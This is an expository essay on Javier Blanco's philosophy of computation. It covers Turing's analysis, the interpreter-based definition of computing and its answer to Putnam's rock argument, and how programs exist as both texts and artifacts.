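# Javier Blanco on computation and the concept of a program

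## Who Javier Blanco is and the questions he asks about computation

Javier Blanco is a computer scientist at the National University of Córdoba, in Argentina, who writes on the philosophy of computing. He took his doctorate at Eindhoven in 1996. The University of Amsterdam's *Process Algebra* lists his thesis among doctoral work in that field, which uses algebra to study systems whose parts run side by side. He is a full professor in Córdoba's faculty of mathematics, astronomy, physics and computing (FAMAF), according to his *Cognición computacional* (Blanco, 2024). FAMAF offers fifth-year students a course on the philosophy of computing, and the syllabus, *Filosofía de la Computación* (2024), includes several of his papers. His co-authors come from different fields. Blanco supervised the computer scientist Renato Cherini's doctoral thesis, *Construcción de programas que manejan dinámicamente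 la memoria*, on programs that manage memory as they run. Pío García is a philosopher of science who studied experiments and simulations with Marisa Velasco in *Exploratory Strategies*. Agustín Berti has a doctorate in literature and works on audiovisual media and technology, according to the newspaper *Hoy Día*. Martín Diller signed two conference papers with Blanco, Cherini and García, in 2010 and 2011.

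The group proposes that an account of computation should start from programs and the interpreters that turn them into behaviour. The proposal responds to questions that go back to the 1930s, when mathematicians first defined exactly what it means to calculate by rule.

### Calculating by rule

An effective procedure is a method that a person can carry out mechanically, step by step, without insight. In long division, for example, a child who follows the steps gets the right answer without knowing why they work. For a long time mathematicians could manage without a sharper definition, because they could show that a problem has an effective procedure by producing one. But proving that a problem has no effective procedure requires a sharper definition, because the proof must cover every possible procedure.

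The work of the German mathematician David Hilbert made the definition urgent. Bertrand Russell had found a contradiction in Gottlob Frege's attempt to give mathematics a foundation in logic. Hilbert responded with a programme to put all of mathematics on axioms and prove that the axioms never lead to a contradiction. A question that went with the programme was the Entscheidungsproblem (German for "decision problem"), the question of whether a mechanical method can decide, for any formula of first-order logic, whether the formula is valid. First-order logic is the logic of "and", "not", "every" and "some", and a valid formula is one that stays true whatever its symbols stand for. For example, "If someone loves everyone, then everyone is loved by someone" has a valid form, but its converse does not.

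Blanco, García and Cherini (2011), in *Convergencias y divergencias en la noción de computación*, describe the problem more loosely, as deciding whether a first-order sentence of mathematics is true. Truth in arithmetic is harder to establish than validity. If a formula is valid, a search through all possible proofs will eventually find a proof of it, but if it is not valid, the search may never end. No such search can confirm every truth of arithmetic, which follows from Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem.

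### Turing's machine

In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing supplied the missing definition. He began with a human "computer", then the name of a job. In *Intérpretes*, Blanco, Cherini and García (2017) describe this person as working by routine, with pencil and paper, and having limited perception and memory. Turing reduced the work to operations so small that nobody could usefully break them down further. The person looks at one square of a paper tape, may change the symbol there, may move to the next square, and then goes on to the next instruction.

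A Turing machine is a finite table of such instructions, together with a tape as long as the work requires. At each moment the machine is in one of a fixed number of states, which correspond to the person's states of mind. Using the table below, the machine adds one to a binary number, starting on the last digit in the state "carry".

| State | Symbol read | Symbol written | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
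| carry | 1 | 0 | one square left | carry |
| carry | 0 | 1 | none | done |
| carry | blank | 1 | none | done |

Suppose the tape holds 1011, which is eleven in binary. The machine reads the last 1, writes 0 and moves left, so the tape holds 1010. It reads another 1 and does the same, which leaves 1000. It then reads a 0, writes 1 and goes into the state "done". The tape now holds 1100, which is twelve, and the machine stops because the table has no row for "done". The machine uses the row for the blank square with a number like 111, where the carry goes past the left-hand end.

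Nothing in the table refers to numbers. Suppose an observer took the mark 1 to mean zero and the mark 0 to mean one. For that observer, the tape starts at four and ends at three, and the same table subtracts one from any number except zero.

A programming language also has a syntax, which determines which strings of symbols count as programs, and a semantics, which determines what each program does. In Python, the line `x = x + 1` raises the stored value of x by one. In Haskell, the same characters define x in terms of itself, and a computer that tries to work out x never reaches an answer.

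### One machine for every table, and a limit

The rows of a table are made of symbols, so a tape can hold them in a fixed code. Turing showed how to construct a universal machine, which reads a description of any Turing machine, including itself, followed by that machine's data, and behaves as that machine would. The universal machine records the described machine's state and position on its own tape, finds the matching row, carries it out, updates the record and repeats.

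So changing a machine's behaviour no longer requires a new machine, only a new text. Blanco, García and Cherini contrast this with Descartes's argument that any physical device is tied to particular tasks while human thought is universal. In his lecture *La peligrosa idea de Turing* (Blanco and Ruiz, 2024), which has an introduction by the mathematician Marcelo Ruiz, Blanco describes a machine that "in a certain way is all machines" (in translation). He borrows a comparison from John von Neumann, one of the designers of the early electronic computers. For a clock, or any other automaton before the computer, it is much easier to describe what it does than how its parts fit together, but for a computer it is the other way round.

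Writing programs that take other programs as data also leads to a limit. The halting problem is to write a program that can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop on that input. No such program exists. If one did, called H, a programmer could use it to write another program, D, which takes the text of any program and runs H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text as input. D then loops forever if H reports that the program stops, and stops if H reports that it doesn't. When D is given its own text, it therefore stops if H reports that it won't and runs forever if H reports that it will stop, so H is wrong about D in both cases.

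Turing's own proof was about a related question, whether a machine goes on printing digits for ever; the halting version came later. He then applied his result to Hilbert's Entscheidungsproblem by showing how to write, for any machine, a formula of first-order logic that is valid exactly when the machine at some point prints a certain symbol. A mechanical test for validity would therefore also test whether a machine ever prints that symbol. Turing had already proved that no such test exists, so the answer to the Entscheidungsproblem is no. The American logician Alonzo Church had reached the same answer shortly before by a different method.

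The Universidad Nacional de Córdoba's *Objetos tecnológicos e información* (2019), the plan of a research programme that Blanco directs with García, describes Turing's machine as perfectly deterministic yet unpredictable. This is right as a statement about machines in general, because no single method can predict what all of them will do, though many individual machines are easy to predict (the adding machine above always stops).

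In his lecture, Blanco also applies the limit to people, saying that if no program can solve a problem, human minds cannot solve it systematically either. He dismisses the attempts by the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose to prove from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that minds can do more than any program. Blanco's conclusion follows if "systematically" means by following a method, given Turing's analysis of what following a method is. But Lucas and Penrose deny that all mathematical thinking consists of following a method, and the halting theorem alone does not refute them.

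### How the idea came together and came apart

Blanco, García and Cherini follow Robin Gandy, a logician and former student of Turing, in holding that the notion of the computable came out of a confluence that included the builders of calculating machines as well as logic and Hilbert's programme. They trace these builders from Ramon Llull in the thirteenth century through Pascal and Leibniz to Charles Babbage in the nineteenth. Llull and Leibniz wanted a notation in which to state a problem so that a calculation could settle it, and Leibniz hoped to end even theological disputes this way. Blanco, García and Cherini see the code that gives a universal machine its program and data as a descendant of that notation.

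In the 1930s, then, there were two ways of asking what is effectively calculable. One could ask which problems a mechanical method solves, or which values a formal system of logic allows one to derive. Several mathematicians offered definitions, and the definitions turned out to pick out the same functions. The claim that these are exactly the functions a person can calculate by rule is now known as the Church–Turing thesis. Agreement among the definitions did not persuade everyone, though, since they might all have missed the same thing. By the three authors' account, consensus came only when Turing said in strict terms what a single mechanical step is. They name Church, Stephen Kleene and Gödel among those who then regarded the question as closed. (They also name Jacques Herbrand, who had died in 1931.)

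The question reopened after electronic computers appeared in the 1940s and philosophers of mind took up computationalism, the view that thinking is a kind of computing. Engineers want to know whether a proof about a program guarantees anything about the physical machine that runs it, and philosophers want to know whether a brain computes. These questions are about machines and brains, whereas Turing had analysed a clerk calculating with a pencil.

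Blanco, García and Cherini offer three explanations for this divergence:

- Some of the ideas and problems of the older traditions never made it into the notion of effective computation.
- Many of the later problems are really about something else, and have no direct link with computation.
- People often pose problems about computation in a way that hides their link with effective computation.

They think each of the three explains part of what happened. They do not classify the later disputes under them, so the scheme is more a suggestion than a worked-out history. Babbage's case, which they develop furthest, belongs under the first.

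Babbage designed his Analytical Engine about a century before Turing's paper. It was to be a mechanical calculator that took its instructions from punched cards, an idea he borrowed from Joseph Jacquard's looms, but nobody ever finished building it. Blanco, García and Cherini argue that Babbage arrived at a programmable machine without a theory of the computable, whereas histories of computing sometimes imply that the theory had to come first. They conclude that people can build a computer without a prior theory of computation, but need one to recognise it as a computer.

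The engine was never built, so it supports the first half of the argument only as a design, but that is enough to upset the usual order of the story. The second half is more open to dispute. Babbage wrote in his 1864 memoirs that his engine met the conditions for calculations of unlimited extent, so he had some grasp of how general it was. But he could not have had an exact idea of the computable to check that belief against, or a way to find out what the engine would never be able to do. *Intérpretes* restates the argument a little more cautiously and adds that the theory is needed to define a computer's limits. This version is easier to defend. It also brings out why later readers of Babbage's drawings call the engine a computer, which is that it was programmable and different cards would have made it behave differently without anyone having to rebuild it.

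### The two questions left over

Blanco, García and Cherini identify two problems that Turing's analysis did not settle. The first is how abstract computation relates to physical computation. A Turing machine is a mathematical object and never runs out of tape, whereas a laptop has a fixed amount of memory and sometimes breaks. Several disputes depend on this relation, including whether a program is a text or a physical process and what a mathematical proof that a program is correct adds to testing it. The Church–Turing thesis may also be two separate claims, one about abstract systems and one about concrete ones, and one could be true while the other is false.

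The second question is how to tell which systems compute. Turing's definition separates computable functions from those that are not, but it doesn't provide a way to decide whether a brain, a thermostat or a rock is computing something. One run of the adding machine can count as addition or as subtraction, depending on how an observer reads the marks. If observers may read the states of any object as they please, they can find a computation in every object, a thesis called pancomputationalism. Calling something a computer is then no longer informative.

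## Programs, interpreters and the question of which systems compute

Blanco and his colleagues decide whether a system computes by looking at what it does when someone gives it a program. They presented the idea at two conferences before writing it up at length. Blanco, Cherini, Diller and García gave the first paper, "Interpreters as computational mechanisms", at a conference on computing and philosophy in October 2010. Blanco, Garcia and colleagues (2011) made the case again the following July in the four-page *A Behavioral Characterization of Computational Systems*. *Convergencias y divergencias*, from December 2011, gives the full definitions.

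### The definitions

In this account, a behaviour is a description of the events in a system that an observer chooses to count as relevant. Someone who watches a computer's screen and someone who measures its temperature will describe different behaviours of the same machine. The relevant events are often the inputs and outputs. A program is a piece of syntax that encodes a behaviour, and an interpreter is whatever produces the behaviour from the program.

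Blanco, García and Cherini also put this mathematically. Take a set P of pieces of syntax and a set B of possible behaviours. An interpreter is a function

i : P → B

that assigns a behaviour b to each program p. P is then a programming language. To keep things simple, the authors assume that each program already contains any data it needs.

A function is an abstract object, so they need a further definition to connect it with machines. A physical system realises the interpreter i if it can take in any program p of the language and systematically produce the behaviour b = i(p). The system's internal states don't matter and can differ between realisations.

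A calculator that accepts only "a+b" or "a×b", where a and b are single digits, has 200 programs, because there are ten choices for each digit and two operations. If the relevant behaviour is the number on the display, there are 40 different results. The sums cover every number from 0 to 18, and the products add another 21 numbers, up to 81. The programs "3×4" and "2×6" encode the same behaviour because both display 12. The calculator realises the interpreter that maps each program to its result if it shows the right number whenever someone keys in a program, whether it works out the answer or looks it up in a stored list.

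Programmers normally use "interpreter" for software that runs a program directly, unlike a compiler, which translates it first. Blanco uses the word more broadly. Turing's clerk with pencil and paper is an interpreter whose programs are tables of instructions, and the universal machine is an interpreter for descriptions of Turing machines. Computer hardware interprets machine code. A shell, the part of an operating system that accepts typed commands, interprets instructions to copy a file or list a directory. The most familiar example is the interpreter for a language such as Python. In *Los modos de existencia de los objetos computacionales* (2024), Blanco still explains computation with most of the same examples.

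### Simulation and interpretation

The definitions make it possible to compare systems, and Blanco, García and Cherini do so in two ways. Let i and i′ be interpreters for the languages P and P′. Then i simulates i′ if some function c translates every program p′ of P′ into a program of P with the same behaviour:

i(c(p′)) = i′(p′)

They call c a compilation function. Python can simulate the calculator with 200 one-line programs. But a digital kitchen scale that shows whole grams can also simulate it, if an observer treats weights as programs and the displayed number as the behaviour.

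| Calculator program | Number shown | Translation into Python | Translation for the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3+4 | 7 | `print(3+4)` | a 7-gram weight |
| 3×4 | 12 | `print(3*4)` | a 12-gram weight |
| 2×6 | 12 | `print(2*6)` | a 12-gram weight |

The scale can't multiply, so whoever chooses the weight has to do the multiplication. The definition permits this because it only requires the function c to exist, not that anyone could calculate it mechanically. As long as B and B′ contain only behaviours that some program produces, c exists whenever the simulating system can produce every behaviour of the other one. The scale even simulates an imaginary machine that solves the halting problem by displaying 1 for programs that stop and 0 for those that don't. The compilation function assigns a one-gram weight to every program that stops and an empty pan to the rest, and it exists even though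 nobody can calculate it in general.

Interpretation is more demanding, because the system has to do the translating itself. An interpreter i interprets i′ if P contains a single program, int, that takes programs of P′ as its input and satisfies

(i(int))(p′) = i′(p′)

for every p′. In Python, int would read three characters, turn the first and last into numbers, and print their sum or product depending on the character in between. This one program does the work of the whole calculator. No weight turns the kitchen scale into a device that responds correctly to "3×4", so the scale doesn't interpret the calculator. Turing already had a name for such programs. García and Blanco, in *Lenguajes y arquitecturas*, describe his "interpretive routines", which let a computer work with a different instruction code from the one its designers had given it.

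Interpretation usually implies simulation as well. Suppose a programmer takes int and replaces the line that reads the input with one that sets it to "3×4". The result is an ordinary Python program that prints 12. Doing the same for each of the 200 calculator programs gives a compilation function, which a text editor could carry out.

The implication fails when a language has no way to fix the input inside the program. For example, a machine might permanently store int as its only program and take typed calculations as input. It interprets the calculator, but its language contains no program that simply shows 12, so by the definition it doesn't simulate the calculator. Interpretation is therefore the stronger relation only if fixing p′ inside int always produces another program of i.

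### Why a programming language need not be Turing-complete

An interpreter can also interpret itself when i and i′ are the same and the language contains a program that can run any program of that language. The universal machine does this for Turing machines, and programmers have written Python interpreters in Python. Blanco, García and Cherini describe self-interpretation as a known property of Turing-complete systems, which can encode every effectively computable function.

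The computer scientists Amnon Eden and Raymond Turner proposed in 2007 that only Turing-complete languages are programming languages. Blanco, García and Cherini reject this test, and their main counterexample is Coq (renamed Rocq in 2025), in which people write programs and proofs that a computer can check. Every function in Coq must stop, because a function that ran forever could let a user "prove" a falsehood. Coq therefore can't encode every computable function, yet computer scientists regard it as a programming language. They also cite a language made of functions that always stop, which Blanco, García and Cherini attribute to "Turner himself" (in translation), but their bibliography lists that work under D. Turner, who is not Raymond Turner.

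Every program in a language like Coq is guaranteed to stop, so the language cannot have an ordinary self-interpreter. Suppose it had one, a program int that could run any program of the language on any input. A programmer could then write another program that takes a program's text, uses int to run that program on its own text, and adds one to the result. This new program must also stop. But when given its own text, it would have to return a number one greater than the number it returns, which is impossible. In Python the same construction causes no contradiction, because the program runs forever.

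The counterexample relies on what computer scientists call a programming language, and Eden and Turner could answer that they use the term loosely. But if someone applied Eden and Turner's test to physical systems, even a laptop would, strictly speaking, fail it, because no laptop has the unlimited memory needed to run every program of a Turing-complete language. It would pass only if we imagined it with as much memory as it needed.

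Blanco, García and Cherini prefer to speak of degrees of computing rather than divide systems into those that compute and those that don't. A rock or a bucket of water is at the bottom because it realises an interpreter with only trivial behaviours. The calculator is higher up, and a digital computer is near the top. But the hierarchies don't provide the single scale that "degrees" suggests. If the relevant behaviours of a traffic light are its colours and those of the calculator are its numbers, neither simulates the other and neither ranks higher. Zenil (2014), in *What is nature-like computation?*, also defines computing by behaviour, but uses a numerical measure of how a system reacts to its input.

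### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

The rock matters because of an argument by the American philosopher Hilary Putnam. In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, he set out to prove that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton that has no input or output. An open system is one that its surroundings can affect, and a finite automaton is an abstract machine with a fixed number of states and rules for moving between them. Chalmers (1996) goes through the proof in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*

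We can match a rock's states from 12:00 to 12:07 to those of an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. Signals from the rock's surroundings constantly change its exact physical state, and Putnam assumes that it is never in exactly the same state twice. We divide the seven minutes into one-minute intervals and call the rock's physical states during them s1 to s7. We then define a new physical state, a, as "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7", and another, b, as "s2 or s4 or s6". The rock now goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, as the automaton goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A. A different grouping would match a different automaton.

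John Searle reached a similar conclusion with a less technical argument. According to Shagrir's *Computation Implementation Cognition*, Searle argued in 1992 that the wall behind him implements WordStar, a word processor. For Searle, whether something computes depends on how an observer describes it. Both philosophers were attacking the idea that having a mind consists in running the right computation. If every rock runs every computation, that idea implies that every rock has a mind.

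Blanco, García and Cherini's definition of realisation blocks Putnam's proof, though they don't analyse the proof step by step. Nobody gives the rock a program between 12:00 and 12:07. Putnam's construction describes one run of one automaton after the event, whereas a system that realises the calculator's interpreter must respond correctly to any of 200 programs. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) illustrates the same reply with multiplication, where matching a physical process to 3×3=9 on one occasion isn't enough because the process must also give the right answers for the other inputs.

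Putnam had a weaker result for automata with inputs and outputs. He argued that any system with a given input-output relation implements every automaton with that relation, whatever the automaton does internally. This worries philosophers who think a mind depends on internal organisation. It is much less of a problem for Blanco, whose definition already ignores internal states.

A drawback of the definition is that it can't distinguish systems that differ only internally. Chalmers compares a machine that always outputs zero with one that tests whether its input is prime and then outputs zero either way. If only inputs and outputs count, both realise the same interpreter. Blanco could separate them by including internal events in the behaviour, but an observer would have to decide to do that.

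In his own reply to Putnam, Chalmers considers the system's internal workings. He points out that the rock merely happened to go through the sequence. To implement the automaton, it would have to move from a to b however it got into a, and it would need suitable transitions for states it never entered in those seven minutes. He then shows that a simple system can meet even these conditions if it has a "clock", a part that reliably passes through a series of states, and a "dial", a part that stays in whatever state someone puts it in. A mark on a rock will do as a dial. Chalmers concludes that automata without input have too little structure to describe a mind.

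He proposes automata whose states have several components, each in its own region of the physical system, with rules for how the components affect one another. This rules out every false implementation anyone is likely to meet, though not every conceivable one. A system could still falsely qualify as an implementation if each component recorded the earlier states of all the others. With three components, the records would triple in length at every step, so after 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long.

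Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argues that over a limited time every open system implements the trace of an automaton running a program. A trace is the sequence of states in a single run. This claim is more modest than Putnam's. It matters if a single run could be enough for a mind, but it does not give a rock a programming language, so Blanco can accept it.

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini excludes the rock in another way. On his mechanistic account, a system computes if it is a mechanism whose function is to manipulate states according to a rule that doesn't depend on what the states are made of. A rock has no such function. The kitchen scale's function is to weigh things, so it isn't a multiplier even when someone chooses weights that make it show the right products. In *Computational Systems as Higher-order Mechanisms*, Fuentes develops a mechanistic view in which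 the parts are general components such as logic gates, whatever their material. The mechanistic account deals with the scale better than Blanco's definition of simulation does, but it needs a theory of what gives a thing its function.

### Who chooses the encoding?

The claim that rocks realise only trivial interpreters depends on how someone observes them. Suppose a person pushes a round stone down a slope 40 times, each time with a different strength, and it stops in a different place each time. An observer can treat the pushes as programs and the stopping places as the calculator's 40 results, and the stone then simulates the calculator just as the scale does.

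Requiring interpretation instead of simulation only partly helps. An observer still has to decide which physical input counts as the text "3×4". If the observer may assign both "3×4" and "2×6" to the push that sends the stone to the place for 12, the observer does the multiplication when choosing the encoding, before the stone moves.

Logicians have a version of this problem too. *Intensional Differences Between Programming Languages* (2025) points out that, if there are no limits on what the digits may stand for, Turing machines can "compute" functions that are not computable. Requiring the encoding to be computable would make the definition of computing circular, and it wouldn't exclude the stone anyway, since a list of 200 translations is always computable.

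A better test is how much of the calculation the encoding already contains. The calculator's keys need only twelve meanings, for ten digits and two operations, and these cover all 200 programs. The same digit keys would also work for longer numbers on a better calculator. The stone needs a list that assigns each calculation to a push, and whoever writes the list must already know the answers. The 2011 definitions don't make this distinction, but they need it to keep ordinary stones at the bottom.

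Some recent work places similar limits on encodings. *Autonomous Physical Computation* (2026) rejects arbitrary mappings and requires a system's physical organisation to preserve the steps of the abstract computation. On this view, a rock doesn't compute its own trajectory merely by following physical laws. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that relabelling a wall's states afterwards doesn't create independent outputs in response to different inputs, and gives the wall a score of about zero. This answers Searle's wall example, but the argument about relabelling doesn't apply to someone who decides in advance what each push of the stone means.

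*What does it mean for a system to compute?* (Wolpert and Korbel, 2025) distinguishes computers that people build from natural systems that people interpret as computers. An engineer decides what a calculator's physical states will stand for before building it. Nobody did this for a cell or a brain, so a scientist has to infer or impose an interpretation of its states.

Wolpert and Korbel also prove that many systems can perform infinitely many computations, depending on the reading. Their proof starts with a system that can act as a universal machine and considers only the inputs that begin with the description of one chosen machine. On those inputs, the system computes whatever the chosen machine computes. This is close to fixing p′ inside int, so the variety in this proof comes from the system being programmable and does not extend to the rock. But they add that many non-universal systems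 also allow many readings, often infinitely many.

A result about neural networks has revived Putnam's argument in a stronger form. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, hold that a system implements an algorithm when interventions on the system have effects that match those of interventions on the algorithm, after some translation between the two. They discuss a 2025 theorem by Sutter and colleagues. If any translation is allowed, a network that solves a task and meets some fairly weak conditions implements every algorithm for that task that could fit inside it. Sutter and colleagues knew these translations existed but found them very hard to identify in practice.

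Geiger and colleagues keep their definition despite the theorem, and say an implementation can be real without explaining much. A translation is more useful if it also predicts what the system will do with inputs other than those used to find it. For example, someone who has seen only a few sums on the calculator can work out what the digits and signs on its keys mean, and then predict the rest. A list that matches key presses to answers one at a time can't be used to predict the result of the next calculation.

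Relativism does return through the encoding, but in a weaker form than Searle's. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) treats computation as a description that depends on an observer, and concludes that it gives no grounds for attributing consciousness to a system. Blanco can accept that computing is relative to an interpreter, and his 2022 paper with García is subtitled "In defense of a relational notion of computation". But once someone has fixed the language, the encoding and the behaviours that count, whether the calculator gives the right answers no longer depends on the observer. Nobody has fixed these things in advance for a brain. To claim in Blanco's terms that a brain computes, a scientist would have to propose a language and an encoding, then check them against behaviour that wasn't used to choose them.

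## How a program is both a formal text and a working artifact

As a text, the calculator program "3×4" has no weight or duration, and it encodes the result 12 whether or not anyone keys it in. When someone keys it in, a current flows and a display lights up, unless the battery is flat. Larger programs have the same two sides. In *Cognición computacional*, Blanco describes programs written by the usual methods as artifacts with logical properties that people can deduce without running them. A mathematician can prove from a sorting program's text alone that it puts every list in order. When the program runs, it may still take an hour, or crash because the computer has run out of memory.

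One response is that a program has a dual nature. Amnon Eden calls the text the "program-script" and what happens when it runs the "program-process". The philosopher Timothy Colburn called software a "concrete abstraction". These names describe the puzzle well, but they don't explain how a text gives rise to a process.

### Programs as technical artifacts

The Dutch philosopher Peter Kroes studied a similar problem in ordinary tools. With Anthonie Meijers, he argued that a technical artifact needs two descriptions, one of its physical structure and one of its function. A corkscrew is a steel spiral with a handle, and it is for pulling corks. Neither description follows from the other, since a different structure could do the same job and the structure alone doesn't determine the function. The function also sets a standard by which a corkscrew that bends is a bad one.

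Raymond Turner applied this idea to programs in *Computational Artifacts* (2018). A program gets its function from a specification, a statement of what the program should do, such as "return the list in ascending order". If the two don't match, the mistake is in the program. Without a specification, nobody could call any of the program's results a mistake.

A corkscrew can break down, but Luciano Floridi, Nir Fresco and Giuseppe Primiero argued in 2015 that a program, considered as a type and not as one stored copy, can't. It may have unwanted effects, but these come from its design, and every accurate copy has them too.

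In *No hay hardware sin software*, Blanco and Berti (2018) object that computers are too versatile to suit accounts that define an artifact by its intended purpose. Kroes could reply that a computer's purpose is to run programs. That would bring him close to Blanco, who holds that running programs is what an interpreter does.

### Where software ends and hardware begins

If programs were purely abstract and computers purely physical, software and hardware would be two fundamentally different kinds of thing. Blanco and Berti call this view a new version of Descartes's dualism, with software as the mind and hardware as the body.

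In his 1978 paper "Three Myths of Computer Science", the American philosopher James Moor rejected the idea of a fundamental distinction between software and hardware. He argued that people can understand a program symbolically, as instructions, or physically, as a part of the machine that controls its behavior. For a given person and computer, he defined software as the programs that the computer can run and whose instructions that person can change, and hardware as everything else. The program inside a washing machine is therefore hardware to its owner and software to the engineer who can rewrite it. This distinction is pragmatic because it depends on what people can do with the machine.

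*Convergencias y divergencias* cites Moor with approval and adds that engineers put some low-level operations into circuits, others into microcode (small programs inside the processor) and others into ordinary software. The programmer often can't tell which. Many personal computers of the 1980s, for example, had no circuits for floating-point arithmetic, the usual way of calculating with fractions. A program that needed it could use an extra chip or slower software that did the same calculations.

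### Effectiveness, programmability and abstraction

In their 2022 chapter "Effectiveness and Programmability", Blanco and García use a relation to explain how text and process are connected. As Blanco summarises the account in *Los modos de existencia de los objetos computacionales*, a computational system must be both effective and programmable. Long division is effective because it needs no insight, and Babbage's engine would have been programmable because new cards would have changed what it did.

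A system can be effective without being programmable, and vice versa. A clock is effective, but nobody can program it to do anything else. A theatre company is programmable in a loose sense, since a new script produces a new play, but the actors need insight to perform it.

An interpreter combines the two properties by taking a code and mechanically producing the behaviour. In the lecture that Blanco and Ruiz published, Blanco calls it "a causal link between encoding and behaviours" (in translation). The word "causal" goes beyond the 2011 definition, because the clerk or circuit that realises a mathematical function causes the behaviour, not the function itself.

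Once the interpreter is fixed, logic determines what behaviour a program's text encodes, while a crash or a flat battery is a fact about the system that realises the interpreter. Running time depends on both the text and the system, because the program largely determines the number of steps and the machine determines how long each step takes. A program can fail because the programmer wrote a text that encodes the wrong behaviour, or because the machine does not produce the behaviour that the text encodes.

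What counts as mechanical depends partly on who or what does the calculating. García and Blanco discuss three claims that Robin Gandy distinguished in 1980, all of which people have called the Church–Turing thesis:

- Church's thesis: whatever is effectively calculable is computable.
- Theorem T, named after Turing: whatever an idealised person can calculate by routine is computable.
- Thesis M: whatever a machine can calculate is computable.

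"Computable" here means computable by a Turing machine. Turing's analysis supports Theorem T because it relies on human limits, such as writing only one symbol at a time. A machine with many parts working in parallel doesn't have that limit. In John Conway's Game of Life, the cells of a grid switch on or off depending on their neighbours, and they all change at once. A Turing machine can simulate the game, but it does so by going through the cells one by one.

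Gandy therefore gave a separate argument for machines. He made some physical assumptions, including a limit on how fast one part can affect another, and proved that machines meeting them compute nothing that a Turing machine can't. So effectiveness in Blanco's sense can't just mean working like Turing's clerk.

Blanco's lecture adds abstraction as a third property but treats it only briefly. He connects it with scale, since programs bridge the gap of about ten orders of magnitude between the hardware and today's applications. Someone who writes `print(3*4)` doesn't have to think about voltages, because other programs handle the levels in between. *Convergencias y divergencias* had already explained that such levels are possible because one interpreter running on another makes a further interpreter.

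A computer can run an interpreter for a new language, but no pattern of punched holes can make a simpler programmable machine such as Jacquard's loom accept a new notation. The 2011 relation of interpretation already captures this difference. Abstraction could also explain it, but Blanco doesn't say what abstraction adds.

### How programmers took over hardware problems

García and Blanco use the two properties to retell the early history of the computer. In the older tradition of calculating machines, effectiveness meant speed, reliability and working unattended, and builders improved it by improving the hardware. Programmability depended on codes, such as the holes in Jacquard's cards, and made a machine flexible.

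The Harvard Mark I still belonged largely to that tradition. IBM built it between 1939 and 1943 for Howard Aiken of Harvard. It read instructions from one punched tape and could take numbers from another, but the two tapes had different formats, and the machine could not run instructions from the registers where it stored numbers. García and Blanco say instructions and data were kept separate for speed, so that the machine could access both simultaneously. Their explanation may owe something to hindsight, since Richard Pawson argued in 2022 that the term "Harvard architecture" came into use decades later, for other machines.

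The EDVAC design stored instructions and data in one memory instead of separating them. J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly planned the machine at the University of Pennsylvania as a successor to their ENIAC, and von Neumann described the design in a 1945 report. Suppose that in such a machine the number 2017 stands for the instruction "add the contents of cell 17". If the program adds one to this number, it gets 2018, which means "add the contents of cell 18". By repeating this step, the program can use a single instruction to add up a long list of numbers. García and Blanco describe the design as sacrificing speed, at least at first, for much greater flexibility.

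Meanwhile, programmers at Harvard were making the Mark I faster without redesigning it. Grace Hopper, a mathematician in the US Navy, had to study its circuits before she could program it, and her manual includes circuit diagrams where it explains programming. The machine ran day and night but still couldn't keep up with wartime demand. In 1944 Hopper and her colleague Richard Bloch began to rewrite its routines so that each calculation took fewer machine cycles. They cut running time by 36 per cent, so the same hardware could do about 56 per cent more work. Hopper also wrote a program to lay out the results, which an operator had previously typed up.

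García and Blanco see this as how programming took over problems that had belonged to hardware. The example supports their view, although Hopper and Bloch could save cycles only because they knew how the machine used them. The faster programs were also more complicated and harder to understand.

Programs became less dependent on particular machines in the 1950s. Hopper's A-0 system, which grew out of work she began on the UNIVAC in 1951, was the first compiler by today's standards. At the time, some people saw such systems as translators and others saw them as extensions of the machine. The programming language Algol 58 made no reference to any particular machine, and the main purpose of its successor, Algol 60, was to communicate algorithms. People could now publish programs for others to read, as well as run them.

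### The same bits, and the same game

Blanco and Berti argue that a program's physical form can't be what makes it the same program when it moves from one machine to another. When someone copies a file from a CD to a solid-state drive, the pits in the disc and the electric charges in the drive have nothing physical in common, yet people still call the result a copy. The sequence of bits isn't enough either, because different interpreters treat it differently. For example, the sixteen bits 01001000 01001001 have at least four readings.

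| Interpreter | What the bits are |
|---|---|
| A text editor | the word "HI" |
| A program that expects a whole number | 18,505 |
| An Intel-type processor in 32-bit mode | two instructions, each of which subtracts one from a stored number |
| The same processor in 64-bit mode | the beginning of an unfinished instruction |

Blanco and Berti conclude that being a program is a relation between a sequence of bits and its digital surroundings. A program can therefore stop being one when those surroundings change. They also mention encrypted files, which could be anything to someone with the key but are noise to everyone else.

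Encryption raises the same problem as the stone in the previous section, where the observer who chose the encoding had already done the multiplication. In a one-time pad, the key is as long as the message, and for any text of the right length some key will "decrypt" the file into that text, so whoever picks the key afterwards supplies the content. With an ordinary cipher, one short key decrypts many long files, so most of the content must come from the files.

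Blanco and Berti's main example of a program outliving its machine is Pong, the video game in which two bars hit a dot back and forth. A cross-head screwdriver is useless on a slotted screw, but the Pong that people played on an Atari console in the late 1970s can now be played on any phone. Blanco and Berti exaggerate when they say that the console, which the game cartridge needed, exists today only as software. Some of the original consoles still work, although the software makes them unnecessary.

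To move the game, someone copies the contents of the cartridge into a file. A program called an emulator then keeps a record in the phone's memory of the state of the console's processor and graphics chip. It reads an instruction from the file, computes what the console would have done, updates the record and draws the picture. The phone's processor interprets the emulator, which interprets the cartridge. Because the phone is much faster than the console, the emulator pauses repeatedly to keep the dot moving at its old speed. The picture and the score are the same, but the feel of the console's rotating knob is gone, so whether this is the same game depends on which events count as its behaviour.

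The first Pong, which Atari put into arcades in 1972, had no processor and no program, only circuits that moved the dot and the bars, so there was no code to copy. Programmers have instead written simulators that read a description of the circuits and work out what each component does. That description has become a program, although Atari's engineers never wrote one. This fits Blanco's relational view even better than the cartridge does, but it also shows how broad that view is. Blanco counts a person following rules as an interpreter, so by his standard the circuit diagram was already a program in 1972, because an engineer could have traced it with a pencil.

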